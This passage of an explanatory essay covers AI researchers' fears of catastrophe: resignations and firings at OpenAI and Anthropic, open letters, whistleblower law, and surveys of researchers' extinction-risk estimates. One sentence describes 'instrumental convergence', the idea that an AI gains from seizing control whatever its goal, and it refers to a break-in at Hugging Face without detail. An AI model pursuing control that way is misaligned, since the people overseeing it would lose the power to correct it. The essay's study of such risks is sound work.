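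Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about what an individual researcher should do. The argument for staying is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a safety researcher at a leading company can work on the actual models and may be able to change how the company trains them. Leaving, on this view, would not make the models safer. In the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon argued that people who accept the race as given are far too sure that no better course exists. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more feasible, and urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

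Each of them has a point, and which is stronger depends partly on the employee's job. The argument from safety work is weak for someone in pretraining, which mainly makes models more capable, and much stronger for someone in Hubinger's position. But safety staff also help a company look responsible, which attracts recruits and reassures governments, and this may be part of what Coxon meant by being complicit.

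Coxon wrote that many of his colleagues at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the risks, while those at Anthropic understood them well but were racing to be first because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. The founders made the same argument, but it suits employees less well because they have little say in how the company uses its lead.

Few people publicly give pay as a reason for staying, though it must matter to many. Few mention the pleasure of the work either, though Hinton gave it as his real reason in 2015. Interviews can sometimes bring out motives that public statements omit. For a 2023 study of software engineers' ethical concerns, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even well-paid engineers often felt unable to act on them, for reasons that included money,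 insecure immigration status and what their employers rewarded. Most of the engineers did not work at frontier labs, where pay is far higher, but a researcher whose visa depends on an employer is in much the same position there.

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was small and not random, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole field, but the interviews suggest that Coxon's main fear was familiar to leading researchers a year before he resigned.

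#### Trying to change a company from inside

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He granted that he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues had hardly any time for that during each launch, as Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports, and he decided that outside pressure would do more.

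Robinson's main complaint was that OpenAI released systems and strengthened the safeguards when something went wrong. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and airlines, who build in layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies have "far less redundancy and rigor" than those industries. LeCun finds aviation's record reassuring, but airlines learned many of these lessons from fatal crashes. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so in 2026, but only after incidents.

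Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers at OpenAI, tried to stay at the company while posting freely about the risks of AI in September. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so (quoted in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). OpenAI dismissed all three about three weeks later.

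OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired give incompatible accounts of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found more than they admitted in their open letter. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

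Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company hasn't published what it found. The dismissals may discourage other people even if OpenAI is right. A researcher who wants to tell an outside evaluator something awkward now has to guess what is allowed, and may lose the job and any unvested shares by guessing wrong. The dismissals also weaken the case for staying to exert influence, since the three used the freedom that was supposed to make staying worthwhile and lost their jobs before the end of autumn.

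### Signing instead of leaving

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven, including Kokotajlo, came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight had left their companies. All four signatories still working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
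- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had largely met the first demand before the letter appeared, because of the reports about Kokotajlo's equity. The fourth would require much more of a company, because employees would judge for themselves whether the other channels had failed. Two years later, the dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni showed that OpenAI was still far from accepting anything like it.

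These demands were about speech, and did not include building anything more slowly. Employees did ask for that in July 2026, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A report linked from ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the signatories as staff of the world's biggest AI companies. They stayed in their jobs. People give up much less by signing than by resigning, so a signature is weaker evidence of conviction. But the letter shows that the worry extends beyond the few who leave, and signatories who stay can object again from inside the companies.

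In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might follow Sam Altman, the dismissed chief executive, to Microsoft unless the board resigned. He was back within days. Many of the employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because a planned sale of their shares was at risk. Employees clearly have power when nearly all of them are prepared to leave together, whereas a letter without a threat is easy to ignore. No comparable majority has ever threatened to leave over safety.

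### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. The Right to Warn signatories pointed out that these laws didn't help them, because most of what they feared was legal. A company may not be breaking any law if it trains a model that its own staff think has a 10% chance of ending the world.

California has partly filled the gap. Since January 2026, a state law has protected certain employees of the largest AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no other law forbids the conduct. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only reports made to the authorities or within the company. Coxon worked on pretraining and complained on X, so the law probably would not have covered him on either count.

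The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November.

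The words "specific danger" would help an engineer who knew that a particular test environment was leaking, but might not help someone who objects to the race as a whole. Protection after a dismissal is also of limited use to an employee who can't prove the reason for it. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies.

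When New York City's council held a hearing on 5 October, the city was considering proposals that included paying whistleblowers a share of any fines, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). This would offset some of the equity that employees lose by resigning. But fines require someone to have broken a rule, so the reward would not help a person warning about conduct that is still legal.

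### What the resignations changed

Coxon's announcement reached more than 100 million people overnight. No earlier resignation from an AI company had attracted nearly as much attention, not even those of Leike and Sutskever, who were far more senior. The timing must have helped, since the Hugging Face break-in had already frightened people. Former employees now regularly serve as expert witnesses. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were expected at the New York hearing. Later that month, at a conference in India, Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. In RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), he compares companies that call the risks fake with tobacco companies that lied about cancer.

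Some critics claim that the public resignations are part of a coordinated campaign to bring in government regulation, but those involved deny it. Before Coxon left, he talked to Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to go. Robinson hired a public relations firm to deal with the attention, but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Neither fact shows much coordination, and a warning can be true even if it was coordinated.

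The attention has not produced a federal law. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, something it said a decade of hearings hadn't done. But the main safety bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July, before he resigned. The act would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Five days after the News International article, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills that had passed a House committee that summer had reached the floor.

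AI was a major issue in the November midterm elections, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what the new majority would do about AI and data centres. Many voters dislike data centres for reasons such as electricity prices, so we can't tell from the poll how much of this concern came from warnings like Coxon's.

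Kokotajlo's refusal, the earliest case, had the clearest effect on company policy. It led OpenAI to change its departure terms, so everyone who has left since has been freer to speak. He succeeded on a narrow point where the company had no good defence, and he had documents to prove his case. Coxon's influence on companies is much harder to trace. Amodei called for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but the summer's incidents had already led both companies to pause some of their work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) raises the possibility that the thread caused the delay, but also that OpenAI may have been planning it anyway.

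No resignation is known to have slowed the work. A month after Coxon left the team that trains Anthropic's models, METR found that the company had sped up. One pretraining researcher is fairly easy to replace, and a company can increasingly give some of the work to its models. The replacement argument is therefore strong as a claim about labour, but it does not account for what Coxon could do by leaving, because as an employee he had hardly any public audience. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its headquarters with protesters who wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors.

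## How common such unease is among AI researchers

We know about the fears of Wiener, Joy, Hinton and Coxon because they voiced them, so we can't infer from their cases how many of their colleagues feel the same. Surveys can also reach researchers who worry in private and those who have considered the danger and dismissed it. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, its leader, Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at major AI conferences, asking nearly the same questions each time.

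### Four rounds of one survey

In 2016, Grace and her colleagues asked people to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports the median answers of the 352 people who responded: 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

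Grace added a more direct question in 2022, asking some of the 738 respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed many more researchers in the next round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to authors from six leading venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. They got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. The median answer to the direct question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

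The survey took place in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds and gone public with their fears that year, but most of their field had not followed them. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines able to do every task would be feasible by 2060, and in 2023 that date moved up to 2047. Yet they were no more afraid than before. The mean answer to the direct question was practically the same as in 2022, when it was 15.7%. On the older question about five outcomes, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The change of venues doesn't seem to explain this, because researchers from the original two venues answered much like everyone else.

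Grace ran the fourth round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 round was larger, although AI Impacts calls this one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited responded, and that the median answer to the direct question had doubled to 10%.

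| Round | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | Mean | Even chance of machines that can do every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (older question) | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

### How a median can double

The mean rose by only about two points while the median doubled. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 11 researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The answers total 179, so the mean is 16.3%. Five of the 11, or 45%, give at least 10%. These figures are close to the real ones for 2023, when between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

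The two most worried people contribute 130 of the 179 points. If they had both answered 10%, the mean would have been 6.3%, and the median would still have been 5%.

If the researcher who answered 5% had instead answered 10%, the median would double to 10%, but the mean would rise only to 16.7%. Something like this probably happened between 2023 and 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them give 10% or more. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% did. The change is real but smaller than a doubling sounds, because it takes a shift of no more than about ten people in a hundred.

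Of the 11 researchers in the example, only one puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Five put it at 2% or less, and two at 50% or more. A headline that reports only the median or mean doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

### Hope and fear in the same person

The survey's older question is more useful for finding ambivalence, because respondents had to give probabilities for both good and bad outcomes. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48.4% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

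Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 33% of all respondents expected AI to go well but saw a substantial chance of disaster. Across the whole sample, 57.8% gave disaster at least a 5% chance, so most of the people who took the danger seriously were hopeful on balance. Among the net pessimists, 58.6% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. De Garis's yes-or-no votes would have put many of these people into one camp or the other.

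This third of the sample is the best available estimate of how common ambivalence is, but it is a rough one, because someone can put the chance of disaster at 5% without being troubled by it. Grace and her colleagues also asked 671 of the respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many respondents probably had the general public in mind. A researcher can consistently think that there is a 5% chance of disaster and that most people who worry about it do so for bad reasons, but this is a less troubled attitude than Hinton's or Coxon's.

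### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London seemed to find the opposite when it surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. When the researchers could describe their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answered that the survey "suggests not".

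The two surveys are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still worry most about fake news because it is already here. Respondents to both surveys ranked their worries in much the same way. In 2024, 83% of the AI Impacts respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals. In the London survey, misinformation also came first, with 77%, followed by the use of personal data without consent, with 65%.

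Karanam therefore has a good point about priorities, since most AI researchers don't think of extinction when they think about harm. But the 3% doesn't show that the other 97% consider extinction very unlikely, because nobody asked them how likely it was. The 33% who called benefits and risks roughly equal are also hard to interpret, since they may include both people who are torn and people who expect little of either.

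For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell roughly into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many knew little about the arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Hinton's point that control helps with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms.

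Reading more about the danger of AI may make researchers worry more, but those who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. LeCun, at least, knows the arguments well and rejects them.

These surveys all predate the break-in at Hugging Face. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, against 29% who expected it to be bad.

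That mixture resembles the earlier results. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and the same share said faster progress would. But the questions differ, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether the events of 2026 changed researchers' minds.

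### How the wording moves the answer

Grace and her colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups. One version was about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, and another was about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control future AI. The second covers only part of the first, since AI could also cause extinction by helping somebody make a weapon. It therefore can't be more probable, but in 2023 it got a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the first. The two groups had 661 and 1,321 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

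An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2023 produced a much bigger effect. They showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who simply gave a percentage. If AI researchers responded the same way, the 5% would mean very little.

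Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by arguing that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures, although they have presumably had more occasion to compare AI with other dangers. Her first argument is persuasive for people who have a definite belief. But many respondents may not have had a number in mind until they were asked for one, and the form of the question could greatly affect their answers.

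The order of questions may matter too. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, after first considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one. Their combined forecast in 2023 was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for tasks, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Thinking about actual jobs may have made them more cautious, but Grace and her colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

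Definitions can change the result just as much. The AI Impacts figures aren't estimates of extinction alone, because "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would include the human zoo that Vie McCoy feared. Grace acknowledges this, and says that some of the respondents' written comments were about other outcomes. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual. These estimates can't be compared directly with 10% over the whole of the future, because a loss of more than $100 billion, such as Hurricane Katrina caused, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

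### Who declines to answer

About 85% of the people Grace contacted in 2023 did not reply. One was Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences, whose authors often care more about present harms.

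People who fear AI may be more eager to take a survey about it, and a self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when researchers put almost the same question to the audience at a Harvard event, the median answer was around 50%.

Grace took more trouble over nonresponse bias than most people who survey AI researchers. Her invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so the two gaps don't push the result in the same direction. In 2024 she asked people who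 declined the survey for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down.

Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be activists, and their median was also 5%, which is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result. It also makes the result less impressive as a forecast, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same figure as everyone else.

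We can also calculate a minimum that doesn't depend on the views of people who didn't respond. In 2023, 57.8% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about five outcomes put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. That is about 1,560 published AI researchers, or 8% of those invited. Even if everyone else saw no danger, the unease would extend far beyond the few dozen people who have resigned or given interviews.

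Grace criticises the London survey because only 4% of the people invited responded, and because the team didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite. She has a stake in the comparison, but a low response rate is a bigger problem when researchers have done little to measure how it affected their results.

All these samples largely miss two groups: staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers who have left the field. The companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names, so their staff are probably underrepresented, although they are closest to the danger. Field's interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) included only a few of them. AI Impacts writes to people who published recently, so it soon stops contacting anyone who gave up AI research out of fear. A survey of Los Alamos in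 the spring of 1945 would likewise have missed Rotblat, who had already left.

### Their own work

Most of these surveys are about AI as a whole. A medical imaging specialist who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of other people's language models. That researcher fears something near their own work, as Joy did, but may feel no conflict about the work itself.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came somewhat closer to the personal question. They asked 524 machine learning researchers, among other things, whether people like them should work on various military projects. Most were strongly against work on lethal autonomous weapons, as Wiener would have been, but much less opposed to work on logistics. Still, saying that researchers in general should refuse a job is easier than turning one down, and many respondents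 had probably never received such an offer.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, many researchers seemed to want more people to work on safety without feeling that they should do so themselves. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents about Stuart Russell's version of Wiener's argument about giving machines the wrong purpose. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, even though 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, a share that rose to 72% in 2024.

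That is only an inference, because hardly anyone has asked researchers directly. The software engineers David Gray Widder and colleagues studied did talk about their own jobs, but most weren't AI researchers at leading companies. Surveys could fill much of the gap by asking respondents how likely they think it is that their own research will contribute to a catastrophe, and whether this has ever led them to drop a project, turn down a job or leave a result unpublished. AI Impacts, which already pays respondents $50 for about 15 minutes, could add these questions to its survey, and they would take a minute to answer.
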